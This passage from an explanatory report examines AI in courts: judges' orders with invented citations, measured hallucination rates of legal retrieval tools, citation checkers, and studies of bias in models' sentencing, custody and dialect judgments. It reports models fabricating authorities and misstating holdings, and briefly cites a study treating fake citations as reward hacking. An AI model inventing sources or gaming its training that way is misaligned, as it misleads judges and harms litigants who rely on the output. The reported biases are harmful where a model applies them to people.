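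In October 2025, an Argentine appeal court annulled a judgment convicting a man of robbery, though it had found no false citation. The trial judge in Esquel, in Patagonia, had left in the written judgment a chatbot's line offering a reworked passage "ready to copy and paste". The appeal judges noticed the line themselves and ordered a new trial before another judge. They objected that they could not tell how much of the reasoning was the trial judge's own. Under the Indian High Court's approach, the conviction might have survived if the law and the facts were sound. The Argentine judges thought a defendant is entitled to a human judge's reasoning as well as a correct result.

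### Counting the cases

A public tracker kept by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, had logged 2,203 incidents by 19 October 2026. Most concern lawyers or people representing themselves, and only a small minority concern judges.

Charlotin's database collects decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on invented material. It therefore omits fake cases that nobody noticed or that a lawyer quietly corrected before the judge ruled. The total also rises with the use of AI, so it is not an error rate.

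The database probably misses a larger share of judges' errors than of lawyers'. When a lawyer cites a fake case, the judge has good reason to write a decision about it, and Charlotin collects those decisions. A judge who finds a fake case in their own order can replace the order and say very little. Without the state's motion and the reporting that followed, Wingate's order might have left almost no trace. Smith wrote that the appeal court was "lucky" that the state had attached a copy of the original to a later filing.

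### Why a court's error differs from a lawyer's

A brief is only a request, so a judge can ignore one that cites a fake case, and the other side has a strong motive to look the case up. A court order, however, takes effect as soon as the judge enters it. Mississippi officials had to obey the restraining order from 20 July despite its false facts, or risk punishment for contempt.

The parties see a judge's order only once it is in force, and the winner has little reason to look for faults in it. In Mississippi, the loser was a state government, whose full legal staff found the errors within two days. Suppose the judge in the deposit case orders the landlord to repay $1,500 and cites an invented ruling on landlords who return deposits late. The landlord probably has no lawyer and no subscription to a legal database, so he is likely to pay.

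Other people may also rely on the order. A federal trial judge's opinion does not bind other courts, but lawyers are quick to cite such opinions as persuasive authority. Before Neals withdrew his CorMedix opinion, the plaintiffs in another New Jersey shareholder case had submitted it to their judge, and the defendant company had to point out that it was unreliable. An invented case also looks more credible once a court has cited it. Someone who searches for *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk* may find the name in a genuine federal order and take that as confirmation that the case exists.

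Wingate said he removed the original order because people might cite it. He was right about the risk, but a court can prevent it by marking the order as withdrawn and leaving it on the docket. Removing the order also made it harder for the public and the appeals court to see what had gone wrong.

The remedies also differ. A judge can order a lawyer to explain a fake citation, then fine the lawyer or refer the matter to the bar. In September 2025, in another of Wingate's cases, a magistrate judge ordered a lawyer to explain under oath how non-existent authorities had got into a brief. Neither side in the DEI case could demand such an explanation from Wingate. Christina Frohock, a law professor at the University of Miami, told Vance and Bose that the public would probably never learn what had happened unless an appeal court insisted. A senator eventually got the answer, three months after Wingate's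 order.

Appeal, the usual remedy, is slow. The Fifth Circuit ruled fifteen months after the restraining order and imposed no sanction. The teachers and students, who had not caused the errors, lost the injunction and must now argue their case before a new judge. They might have lost the injunction anyway because of the panel's view of the precedents. Some countries punish judges directly, as Spain's judicial council did when it fined one over ChatGPT, but the losing party still has to get the ruling changed.

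### Courts made mistakes before AI

Judges and clerks have always made mistakes with authorities, as defenders of AI in chambers can point out. In 2014 Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting in a Supreme Court case about air pollution, described the Environmental Protection Agency's position in an earlier case as the opposite of what it had been, although he had written the Court's opinion in that case. The Court corrected the text without announcement. Nobody has measured how often judges' orders contained such errors before ChatGPT, so a handful of recent scandals cannot show that courts now make more of them.

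The reply works quite well for some of the errors in New Jersey. A tired intern with no computer could misremember whether a court had granted or denied a motion, or put a paraphrase in quotation marks. It works much less well for Mississippi, because human citation errors usually start from something real, such as an actual case whose number is copied with one wrong digit. The clerk had no real declaration from the four missing witnesses to misread. Before language models, a clerk could hardly have made up four witnesses by accident. The state attorney general's office told Vance and Bose that its lawyers had never seen anything like it.

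A judge who reviews a clerk's draft traditionally looks for weak arguments and misread cases. The judge assumes that the clerk has at least opened the file, and so has had little reason to check whether a witness exists. If the clerk used a model to summarize the docket, that assumption may be false, but the draft will read just as well. Reviewers can also miss a model's errors for other reasons, even when they are looking for them.

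The Georgia case combines an old weakness with a new one. Long before AI, judges signed orders that lawyers had drafted for them, sometimes after barely reading them. Judges were protected because a lawyer could only invent a case deliberately, risking a career over a point the other side could check in minutes. A lawyer who drafts with a model can now give the judge an invented case without knowing it.

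## How far retrieval and citation checking reduce the errors

A court that wants fewer false citations can have the model look up the law before it answers, or use a separate program to check the citations in the finished draft. The first method is called retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval, and the big legal databases already build their AI products on it. Both methods work well against citations to cases that do not exist, but less well against citations to real cases that do not support the point.

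### From question to citation

Without retrieval, a model answers a clerk's question about late deposits from what it retained from training. With retrieval, the software first searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the question, so the model can consult them when it answers. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) give the example of an obscure decision's date, which the model can copy from the database instead of guessing.

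The software first chooses what the model will read. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law*, cut each law into 600-token passages, with neighbouring passages overlapping by 120 tokens, and gave the model the ten that best matched the question. A keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the question. A meaning-based search converts the question and every passage into lists of numbers and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, so it can match "landlord" with "lessor". The model then writes an answer, and the software links its statements to sources. Errors can occur at each step, and Magesh and colleagues found examples in products from LexisNexis and from Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw.

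Retrieval can fail when a question doesn't name the legal issue it depends on. One bar-exam question asked whether a judge should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a suit over a fatal plane crash. The answer depends on negligence law, which a lawyer would have recognized before searching. Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product that searches the publisher's practice guides, instead retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases.

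The search may also fetch a source that only resembles the right one. For a question about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated idea. When the researchers asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case decided by another judge. Exact terms matter in law, and meaning-based search, though newer, does not always do better than keyword search. On Das and colleagues' questions about the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, keyword search fetched 82% to 86% of the points in the reference answers, while meaning-based search fetched 65% to 67%.

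A passage can be genuine and relevant but still not state the law that applies, because law libraries keep overruled cases alongside the cases that overruled them, and opposite rules from different states. Lexis+ AI presented a Californian rule on searching cars, from *Arturo D.*, as good law, even though it cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overturned that rule. Splitting decisions into passages can make this problem worse, because the model may not receive the passage that rejects a rule.

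A model may misread a source even when the right text is in its prompt. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research reported that a court had recognized users' full intellectual property rights in things they made in the online game *Second Life*, but the court was only describing what the defendant company had announced. This mistake is easy to make with judicial opinions because they set out the losing side's arguments, often at length, before rejecting them.

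Finally, the software has to attach the sources. Westlaw's product sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing any case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that it added citations after writing the answer and left out any that Westlaw's own system marks as bad law. If so, readers lost the citation that would have warned them the case was overruled.

### What tests of retrieval found

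In 2024 LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and Thomson Reuters said that retrieval avoided hallucinations. That spring Magesh and colleagues put 202 legal questions to three of the companies' products and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim, and as incomplete if the product refused to reply or cited no authority.

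| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Most common cause of its hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | Poor search (47%) |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | Faulty reasoning or reading (61%) |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | Faulty reasoning or reading (49%) |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without retrieval, so retrieval helped, but they still hallucinated, contrary to their advertising. A link to a real case shows only that the case exists, not that it supports the answer. Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's low hallucination rate partly because it failed to give a usable answer to most questions.

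These figures are out of date. LexisNexis had already released a new version by the time the study came out. The researchers also chose hard questions on purpose, so the rates don't estimate how often the tools err in everyday use. But users still get into trouble with such products. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that in October 2026 a federal court in New York reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

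In a more recent study, *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight systems, combining two kinds of search, by keyword and by meaning, with four models. They asked each system 317 questions about the GDPR, in English, and Luxembourg's civil code, in French. A program then split every answer into single factual claims and looked for claims that neither the reference answer nor any retrieved passage supported. The share of answers with at least one such claim ranged from 8.3%, for keyword search with GPT-5 on the civil code, to 48.3%, for meaning-based search with the small Llama 3 model on the GDPR.

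Small error rates add up over a long answer, as they do over a draft with many citations. If each claim independently has a chance c of being unsupported, an answer with n claims contains at least one such claim with probability

1 − (1 − c)ⁿ

On the GDPR, the GPT-5 system with keyword search made 17.9 claims per answer, and 1.5% of claims were unsupported. The formula predicts that 1 − 0.985^17.9, or about 24%, of answers would contain at least one unsupported claim. Das and colleagues observed 20.1%. The observed figure is lower partly because the errors clustered, with 51 unsupported claims in only 30 of 149 answers. Answers also varied greatly in length, which lowers the expected share. On the civil code, the same system made 7.5 claims per answer, and 1.2% were unsupported. The formula predicts 8.7%, close to the 8.3% observed.

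So the system's accuracy per claim was almost the same for both laws. Its GDPR answers were flawed more than twice as often mainly because they were longer. A research memo for a judge may contain a hundred claims. If each has a 1.5% chance of being unsupported, the memo would have a 78% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim.

The 8.3% is also less reliable than it looks. GPT-4 generated the 317 questions, although a legal expert checked them. An outside expert then wrote 142 new questions, and the researchers retested six of the systems on them. The civil-code error rate for GPT-5 with keyword search rose to 33.8%, the same as for one of the Llama systems. GPT-4 with meaning-based search had the lowest error rates this time, 4.2% on the GDPR and 8.5% on the civil code. The researchers rightly stress that GPT models again tended to beat Llama, but a court could not have relied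 on the first ranking to choose a product.

Questions built on a false premise were among the hardest. One asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, although it has no such requirement. On the outside expert's 26 false-premise questions about the GDPR, all six systems made more errors than on general research questions, with between 11.5% and 53.9% of each system's answers flawed. On the civil code, four of the six did worse on false-premise questions than on general ones. The commercial products of 2024 had handled false premises better than any other type of question, but Magesh and colleagues counted some refusals on those questions as correct, which may explain part of the difference.

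False premises are common in court work, because each party's brief describes the law as that party would like it to be. Suppose the landlord argues in its brief that the thirty days run from the date the tenant gives a forwarding address. A clerk who asks the model for the leading case on that rule has assumed that the rule exists.

Das and colleagues' measure counts a claim as supported if a retrieved passage supports it, even if the passage is irrelevant or misapplied. For the GPT-5 system with keyword search on the GDPR, 47.5% of all claims had support in a relevant passage but did not appear in the reference answer. Das and colleagues attribute such claims to misreading or overgeneralizing, although many may be harmless extra detail. Their rates are not comparable with those of 2024, because lawyers then counted an inapplicable source as an error.

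The program that judged the claims was unreliable at spotting contradictions. When Das and colleagues compared its judgements of GDPR claims with a legal expert's, it had found one of seven real contradictions, and fewer than 3% of the claims it labelled contradictory really were. The paper's figures for contradicted claims therefore deserve little weight. In five of sixteen cases, they also show more answers with a contradicted claim than with any unsupported claim, which should be impossible.

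### Checking the citations afterwards

A citation checker looks for errors in a finished text. To test such checkers, Liu and colleagues assembled 1,300 excerpts. They took 1,000 from federal appeal briefs filed before ChatGPT and planted errors of their five types in half of them. The other 300 were statements by models of what a case held, most of them wrong. The systems had to find the errors in 390 of these excerpts. Most of the systems could search the web, open decisions and look up citations in CourtListener, a free case database.

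Two numbers describe how well a checker does. Recall is the share of real errors that it flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are real errors. A program that flags every citation has perfect recall and is useless, because its precision is very low. Researchers often combine the two in a score called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

With search tools, GPT-5 flagged 84.4% of the real errors in the test (its recall), compared with only 58.2% without them. But only 40.8% of the passages it flagged with search tools contained errors (its precision). For every 100 real errors, it flagged about 207 passages, of which about 84 contained errors and 123 did not. Its F1 score, which is high only when both recall and precision are high, was 55.0%.

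A later test with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, showed the opposite pattern. Its precision was 76.1% and its recall was 62.8%, and its F1 of 68.8% was the best in the study. The two systems also differed by type of error.

| Type of error | Recall, GPT-5 with search tools | Recall, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | 100% | 93.5% |
| Mismatched name | 100% | 83.8% |
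| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented holding | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% | 3.6% |

(The paper prints an impossible margin of error beside the 3.6%, but the figure fits the system's overall recall.)

GPT-5 may still be the better checker for a court, although Claude Code has the higher F1. Per 100 real errors, GPT-5 caught about 22 more than Claude Code but raised about 103 more false alarms, or a little under five for each extra error caught. GPT-5 is therefore the better choice if missing an error does more harm than about five needless look-ups. For a judge about to sign an order, it probably does, at least if the error concerns a holding and not a page number.

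A larger share of a checker's flags would be false in real drafts than in the test, because errors would be rarer. About a quarter of the citations in the full collection contain an error, far more than a careful draft should have. After dozens of false alarms, a clerk may stop taking the flags seriously.

Checking also takes many steps, each a single action such as looking up a citation or searching a decision. GPT-5 averaged 15.3 steps per excerpt, and the average excerpt contained between three and four citations. It reached the 30-step limit in 29.5% of excerpts, sometimes with citations still unchecked. It wasted some steps by repeating an identical citation look-up in 39.7% of excerpts. The longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000 citations over 193 pages, and checking it at the same rate would take about 4,400 steps. A computer can do that, but the researchers warn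 that the systems become less reliable on long documents.

Both models are older than the best ones now available. Newer models will probably waste fewer steps and read more accurately, but they still cannot check a page citation against a text that has no page numbers.

### What closed databases do to checking

American judicial opinions belong to the public, but no free collection contains all of them. The federal courts' own system charges by the page, and commercial databases can charge up to $100 for a single search. CourtListener is free but incomplete, and it does not show whether a later court has overruled a case. Of the decisions the checkers opened, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers, which largely explains why the checkers did poorly on citations to the wrong page.

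The gaps also cause false alarms. The test excerpts included 132 correct citations that a CourtListener look-up could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the weaker systems, flagged 65.9% of them as errors, apparently because it treated a failed search as proof that the case was fake. GPT-5 flagged 25%. It confirmed 40 of the 132 by other routes, such as finding another decision that cited the same case, and left 33 undecided.

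A citation checker for courts should record a citation it cannot match as unverifiable, not as fabricated. Otherwise, it may lead a judge to accuse a lawyer of inventing a genuine case. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a study of how training affects invented references, takes this approach when CourtListener has no match for a legal citation.

Better access to judgments makes citations easier to check in Canada. CanLII, a free database run by the country's law societies, has nearly complete coverage of judgments since 2001, so an Ontario tribunal could say that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII", as Liu and colleagues report. An American court cannot expect the same check from someone without a lawyer or a subscription to a legal database.

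Judges are better placed to check citations because many already use Westlaw or Lexis. A citation checker inside such a database would have the page numbers and records of overruled cases that the free tools lack.

### When the right case is not there

Retrieval and checking both depend on a model reporting when it has found nothing suitable. M. Mikail Demir tested this in *Commit or Abstain?* with 5,314 passages from American opinions. Each passage cites a case but omits the words that state its holding, and the model must choose the right holding from five. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these". In 1,670 items, he replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so that "none" became the correct answer.

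The six ordinary text-writing models in the test still chose a holding in 37.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 85.6% (GPT-4o-mini) of those items. GPT-4o-mini is old, but Claude Haiku 5.5 was nearly as bad, at 81.1%. In one item, a court declines to invent a remedy for an appellant and cites *In re Bernal*, and all six models picked the same wrong holding.

Asking the model to rate its confidence does not solve the problem by itself. In a pilot with 1,000 questions, GPT-6 Luna's confidence ratings averaged 91% when it chose the wrong holding.

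These are mostly small, cheap models, and Demir ran them with little or no step-by-step reasoning, so the leading models may well do better. The missing holding is also artificial. In practice, an authority may be missing because no court has decided the point or because a later court overruled the only case. The test still resembles a common situation, since a search engine nearly always returns something and the model has to determine whether the best result is good enough.

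Demir also tested four "decision models", a type of system that became popular in September 2026. They are built on language models, but instead of writing text they return a probability for each option, so the user can set the probability an option must reach before the system chooses it. The most cautious, Jev, wrongly chose a holding in 30.1% of the items without a right answer. But it also answered "none" in 26.2% of the items that did have one, while no text-writing model did so in more than 8%.

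### When a second opinion pays

Since the two kinds of model often fail on different questions, Demir combined them. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered first, and the software accepted its answer only if pplx-decider, a decision model from Perplexity, chose the same option. A person reviewed any disagreement. On 3,720 items, this cut wrong citations from 18.4% to 9.4% but raised needless reviews, where the right holding was among the options, from 3.0% to 12.7%. The second model added only about 1% to the computing cost.

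Whether this is a good trade depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than a needless review. If a wrong citation costs as much as k reviews, the total cost per 100 items is

k × wrong citations + needless reviews

The table applies this formula to Gemini alone and to the pair. The last column adds a comparison that Demir did not make, in which a person reviews every item and makes no mistakes. That produces no wrong citations and about 69 needless reviews, because 69% of the items contained the right holding.

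| Cost of a wrong citation, in reviews (k) | Gemini alone | Gemini and pplx-decider | A person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.4 | 22.1 | 68.6 |
| 5 | 95.0 | 59.7 | 68.6 |
| 10 | 187.0 | 106.7 | 68.6 |

The second model prevents 9.0 wrong citations but requires 9.7 extra reviews, so it is worth using if avoiding one wrong citation justifies more than about 1.1 reviews. Almost any user would accept that. But if avoiding one justifies more than about six reviews, it is better to have a person review everything. Demir's own results support this. At k = 10, the best policy for most pairs of models sends more than half of the items to a person and lets through wrong citations in about 2% of items or fewer.

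Nobody has measured k for legal research. It may be close to 1 for a clerk who will open the cases anyway, but is probably well above 6 for an order that a judge is about to sign. By this arithmetic, agreement between two models is a good filter for research but a poor substitute for reading the authorities cited in a final order.

The exact thresholds depend on the test. Demir removed the right holding from 31% of the items. If it were missing less often in practice, there would be fewer wrong citations to prevent, and the case for reviewing everything would be weaker. Reviewers also miss errors, which weakens the case further.

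A court could run such a check without sending confidential files to an outside company. In about 90 minutes on one workstation, Demir trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to imitate Jev's probabilities. The copy was 63.8% accurate, compared with 63.9% for Jev. It also reproduced Jev's mistakes, so a court would first have to test the copy on the court's own work.

### Which errors still need a reader

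Software can now catch nearly all non-existent cases and mismatched names if it can search a complete database. It can also catch most altered quotations where the full text is available, because an ordinary text search will show whether the words are there. Checking page numbers requires an edition with pages. The main obstacle to catching these errors is that courts lack access to the texts, so a better model would not help much.

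Misrepresented holdings are harder to detect, and they are common. Of the 2,203 matters in Charlotin's public tracker, 933 involve a real authority cited for something it does not support. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested whether seven models could detect this when given the full decision, using 3,396 short claims about recent decisions of New York's highest court. Six models judged at least 90% of the claims correctly, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 97%. It may have had an advantage, because the researchers also used it to help build the test.

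The models wrongly marked 15.4% of the claims that a decision did not address as supported, compared with 4.3% of the claims that it contradicted. The most difficult of the unaddressed claims mentioned a plausible precedent that the decision never cites. The models also had some trouble telling a majority opinion from a dissent, which matters because only the majority opinion makes law.

Some of these errors are debatable. One claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision identifies the crime only by its statute number, so the researchers labelled the claim unsupported, but most models accepted it, as many lawyers would. The models were relying on their training for what the statute covers, which would be dangerous with a less familiar law or one that had changed.

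For all but 8 of the 3,396 claims, at least one of the seven models was right, so checking with several models could catch most of the errors that any one of them misses. But *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) reports that models tend to accept a citation to the right case even when the cited page is wrong.

A checker that compares one sentence with one decision cannot tell whether the decision is still good law or binds the court hearing the case. Commercial databases help by marking overruled cases, but the mark applies only to the case that the draft cites. In an early trial, Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about abortion law, and it cited a real case with a positive mark that described a standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. Checking only the mark would have missed a problem that someone who knew the field would have seen at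 once.

Citation checkers also do not find relevant cases that a draft omits. A draft can cite five decisions accurately and leave out the one that reached the opposite conclusion. A second search or the losing party's brief may include the missing case, but somebody has to compare the search results or the brief with the draft.

Citation checkers also do not verify the facts of the dispute. A checker would have missed the four doubtful witnesses in the Mississippi order, because no legal database lists witnesses' statements.

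## Bias in models' decisions, compared with bias in judges'

A draft can cite real cases accurately and still treat a party unfairly. Bias here means a systematic difference in treatment caused by something the law says should not count, such as a defendant's race or a parent's sex. Many models have such biases, as do judges, so a court considering a model needs to know how the two compare.

### How bias gets in

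A model learns from past decisions and other text, and it picks up unfair patterns along with fair ones. *Gender Bias in LLMs* (Harašta, Vašina and colleagues, 2026) notes that Czech custody law is neutral between the sexes, but that Czech courts gave mothers sole custody in 86.6% of cases in 2012 and 64.5% in 2024. Some of the difference between mothers and fathers may reflect which parent had looked after the children, but a model trained on the judgments may simply learn that children go to their mothers.

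Gaps in the training text also matter. African American English is a dialect with its own consistent rules. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), it makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training collections, and developers' filters remove it more often than other text.

Developers can add bias when they tune a model. They often use a reward model, a second program that scores answers roughly as human raters would, and train the main model to earn high scores. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models were on average 4% less accurate at matching human preferences on texts in African American English than on texts in mainstream English, and often scored them below equivalent mainstream texts. A model trained on such scores can learn to favor mainstream English too.

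A model's instructions also affect its decisions. In *Judge AI*, the defendant's character made no measurable difference when GPT-4o was told to decide a criminal appeal as a judge, but it did when GPT-4o was told to assess the same ruling as a legal scholar.

The wording of the case file may also bias a model. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) reports that nine models' moral judgments varied significantly between versions of a sentence that differed only in gender or pronoun. The study used 550 sentences, each in 27 versions. Litigants write much of what a court reads. If the tenant in the deposit case submits her text messages, they may reveal her background even if nobody mentions it.

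### The paired test

To look for bias, researchers prepare two versions of the same file that differ in one legally irrelevant detail, then compare the outcomes. If the files are identical in every other way, the detail must account for any consistent difference. The simplest measure is the difference in rates:

difference = (wins with version A ÷ number of files) − (wins with version B ÷ number of files)

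Suppose a court tests a model on 100 deposit disputes. Each has two versions, which differ only in the tenant's name. The results might look like this:

| | Tenant wins in version B | Tenant loses in version B |
|---|---|---|
| **Tenant wins in version A** | 56 | 14 |
| **Tenant loses in version A** | 6 | 24 |

The tenant wins 70 times with name A and 62 times with name B, a difference of 8 percentage points. But the outcome changes in 20 files, 14 in favour of name A and 6 in favour of name B. Many of those changes may have nothing to do with the name, because the software picks tokens partly at random and can give different answers for the same file on different runs.

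This random variation is unfair, since two tenants with the same case can get different results. Unlike bias, though, it does not burden one group more than another, and it averages out over many runs. If the names made no difference, the 20 changed files should split roughly evenly, like coin tosses. A split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 happens by chance about 12% of the time, so this test would not establish bias. With 1,000 files and the same proportions, the split would be 140 to 60, which chance could not plausibly explain.

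The test works only if the detail really is irrelevant in law. That is sometimes harder to arrange than it sounds.

### Sentencing in Chinese criminal cases

In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) report the largest test of this kind on court cases. They took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and made 177,100 versions of the facts, changing one detail at a time. The 65 details included the defendant's sex and wealth, the victim's religion, the judge's age and whether the court broadcast the trial online. They left out cases where a detail could lawfully matter, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery case. They told each model that it was a judge proficient in Chinese law and asked for a sentence.

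The researchers first set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they choose tokens, to zero. Changing a detail still changed the sentence in 7.5% to 58.8% of the judgments, depending on the model. To see whether the changes had a consistent direction, the researchers ran 96 comparisons per model. At the threshold they used, chance alone would make about ten of these look significant. Each model had between 12 and 39 significant comparisons, and for 14 of the 15 models chance was not a plausible explanation.

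The table gives the average effect on sentence length for three of the models. The percentages are approximate because Hu and colleagues measured the effects on a logarithmic scale.

| Detail changed | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GLM-4 | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant is a woman, not a man | +11% | −3% | −3% |
| Defendant has no savings, instead of a million yuan | −5% | −5% | −6% |
| Judge has no savings, instead of a million yuan | +12% | +7% | +9% |

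On a three-year sentence, 12% is a little over four months. The effect of the judge's own savings is the clearest case of bias in the study, because no theory of punishment makes them relevant. Some other effects are less clearly bias. Several models gave longer sentences when a higher court heard the case, but higher courts in China usually hear the more serious cases. A model may therefore have treated the court's rank as a sign of how serious the crime was.

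Hu and colleagues conclude that the models' biases tend to mirror those of real courts, for example in leniency towards women. However, their appendix shows that GLM-4-Flash, Qwen2.5-7B and both sizes of Gemini 1.5 Flash gave women longer sentences than men. Models evidently differ in the direction of their bias as well as its size, so a court cannot assume that a test of one model applies to another.

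At a higher temperature, the models changed their sentences far more often, in 28% to 84% of judgments, but fewer details had a significant effect. The bias probably remained but was harder to detect because the sentences varied more. An erratic model can therefore pass a bias test that an equally biased but more consistent model fails.

The models that came closest to the real sentences also had more biases. That would make sense if predicting courts' decisions partly means reproducing their unfairness. However, none of the models came very close, with an average error of more than five years, and most were small models that no court would now choose. Within this sample, newer and larger models were no fairer.

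### Parents in a Czech divorce

Since January 2026, Czech judges have set the share of time a child spends with each parent after a divorce. Harašta and colleagues asked four models to set that share in an invented case. One parent always had a problem, such as heavy drinking, secret debts or violence towards the other parent. The parents were called Adam and Eve in one version and Parent1 and Parent2 in the other. The researchers ran each combination 20 times.

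Parent2, like Eve, had taken parental leave and earned less. Those facts might be good reasons to give a parent more time, whatever the parent's sex, so the gap between Adam and Eve has to be compared with the gap between the two unnamed parents. The last column gives the difference between the two gaps.

| Model | Adam's share when he has the problem | Eve's share when she has it | Parent1's share | Parent2's share | Effect of the names, in points |
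|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 31.4% | 35.4% | 32.8% | 31.8% | 5 in Eve's favour |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.3% | 48.9% | 31.7% | 34.5% | 15 in Eve's favour |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.5% | 33.0% | 27.3% | 30.2% | 5 in Eve's favour |
| Llama 3.3 | 37.7% | 40.7% | 38.5% | 41.6% | None |

There is no sign that the names affected Llama 3.3's decisions, since it favoured Eve over Adam by three points and Parent2 over Parent1 by the same amount. The names apparently did affect the decisions of GPT-5 nano and Gemini. The clearest example is a parent who moves the children to Prague without the other's consent. After such a move, Gemini gave Adam 33% of the time and Eve 74%, compared with 42% for Parent1 and 65% for Parent2.

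The large figure for Claude Haiku 4.5 is suspicious. When Eve had repeatedly attacked her husband, the model gave her 68% of the time with the children, but it gave Parent2, her counterpart in the neutral version, 30% for the same conduct. When she controlled the children's social contacts, Eve got 60% and Parent2 got 38%. Eve's shares are close to the other parent's in the neutral version. Perhaps the model wrote the two shares in the opposite order and the researchers' program credited Eve with Adam's. This would be hard to check now because Harašta and colleagues generally did not keep the models' full answers.

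The researchers call their results preliminary and ran no significance tests. About 13% of the runs produced no usable share. The models were also cheaper ones, but this matters less because people who cannot afford a lawyer are likely to use cheap models.

### Victims and prestige

People tend to think better of those who have suffered harm and to let status affect unrelated judgments. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Sierra Liu (2026) tested five models for both tendencies, running each version of a story ten times and comparing the averages with earlier results for people.

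To test the effect of being a victim, she had models rate the moral character of Lucia, a student who lends a classmate her iPad. The classmate returns it in one version and breaks it in the other. Lucia behaves identically in both, but people rate her about half a point higher on a nine-point scale when the iPad breaks. DeepSeek V3.1 also raised its rating by half a point, and the other models raised theirs by more, up to 1.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models were rating character rather than giving verdicts, but courts make similar judgments when they decide whom to believe.

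The tests of prestige produced smaller effects than in people, with some exceptions:

| What changed | Effect in people | Effect in models |
|---|---|---|
| Employer guilty of discrimination is a prestigious firm, not an ordinary one | Damages 3 times as high | 1.6 to 3.1 times as high |
| Person who stole from patients is a doctor, not a receptionist | Sentence 8 months longer | From 3 months shorter to 13 months longer |
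| Expert who finds the defendant fit for trial is from Ohio State, not Yale | Death sentence 1.5 points likelier, on a 10-point scale | 0.1 to 0.6 points likelier |

The 13-month difference comes from DeepSeek V3.1. Three other models differed by three months or less in either direction, which could easily be random variation with ten runs each, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave no usable sentence. The doctor's occupation may well be relevant too, since a court might reasonably regard theft from one's own patients as a worse breach of trust when a doctor commits it.

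The models' answers varied widely around these averages. In the discrimination case, Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million. Some models rated the likelihood of a death sentence anywhere from 3 to 9 out of 10 for the same kind of case. That range would matter much more to a defendant than an average difference of half a point between Yale and Ohio State. The figures for people also come mostly from experiments with members of the public or mock jurors, so they do not show how the models compare with judges.

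### Race and dialect

In 2024 Hofmann and colleagues found that models spoke well of African Americans when a prompt stated a person's race but made negative judgments when only the person's dialect indicated it. *Dialect vs Demographics* notes that the contrast was especially sharp in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in which tuning with human feedback had suppressed open prejudice but not hidden prejudice.

Later models have the same problem. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China. Every model rated texts in African American English as less professional in tone than texts in standard English, and rated their writers as less educated. All 19 also rated the texts as angrier, but the difference was statistically significant for only nine. Sixteen rated the writers as less intelligent.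 The pattern was much less uniform when a name, rather than dialect, indicated race.

*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) tested models developed in ten institutional and national settings and found that they associated the dialect with words such as "shady" and "aggressive". It measured the probabilities of words, and neither study asked a model to decide a case, so the studies do not show how many verdicts would change. They do identify a risk in an ordinary supporting task. If a clerk has a model summarize a witness's statement and the summary describes the witness as hostile, the judge may believe the witness less without knowing that the dialect affected the summary.

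A person's stated race or religion can also affect a model's decisions, either for or against them. In the moral dilemmas used for *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 decided against Hispanic people more often than in their favour, by about 16 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also decided against Hispanic people more often, by 4 points, but it decided in favour of Muslims more often than against them, by 7 points.

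*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that including a person's race and gender shifted GPT-4.1's answers by an average of 3.85 logits (units of log-odds). A shift of that size multiplies or divides the odds by about 47, enough to turn an even chance into 98%. The average ignores direction, so it does not show who gained, but a separate analysis found that answers were systematically more positive for some groups. The paper proposes a form of blinding as a remedy. A court could likewise remove names and sexes from a file before giving it to a model, but it could not remove a witness's dialect without rewriting the evidence.

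### The same appeal before judges, students and GPT-4o

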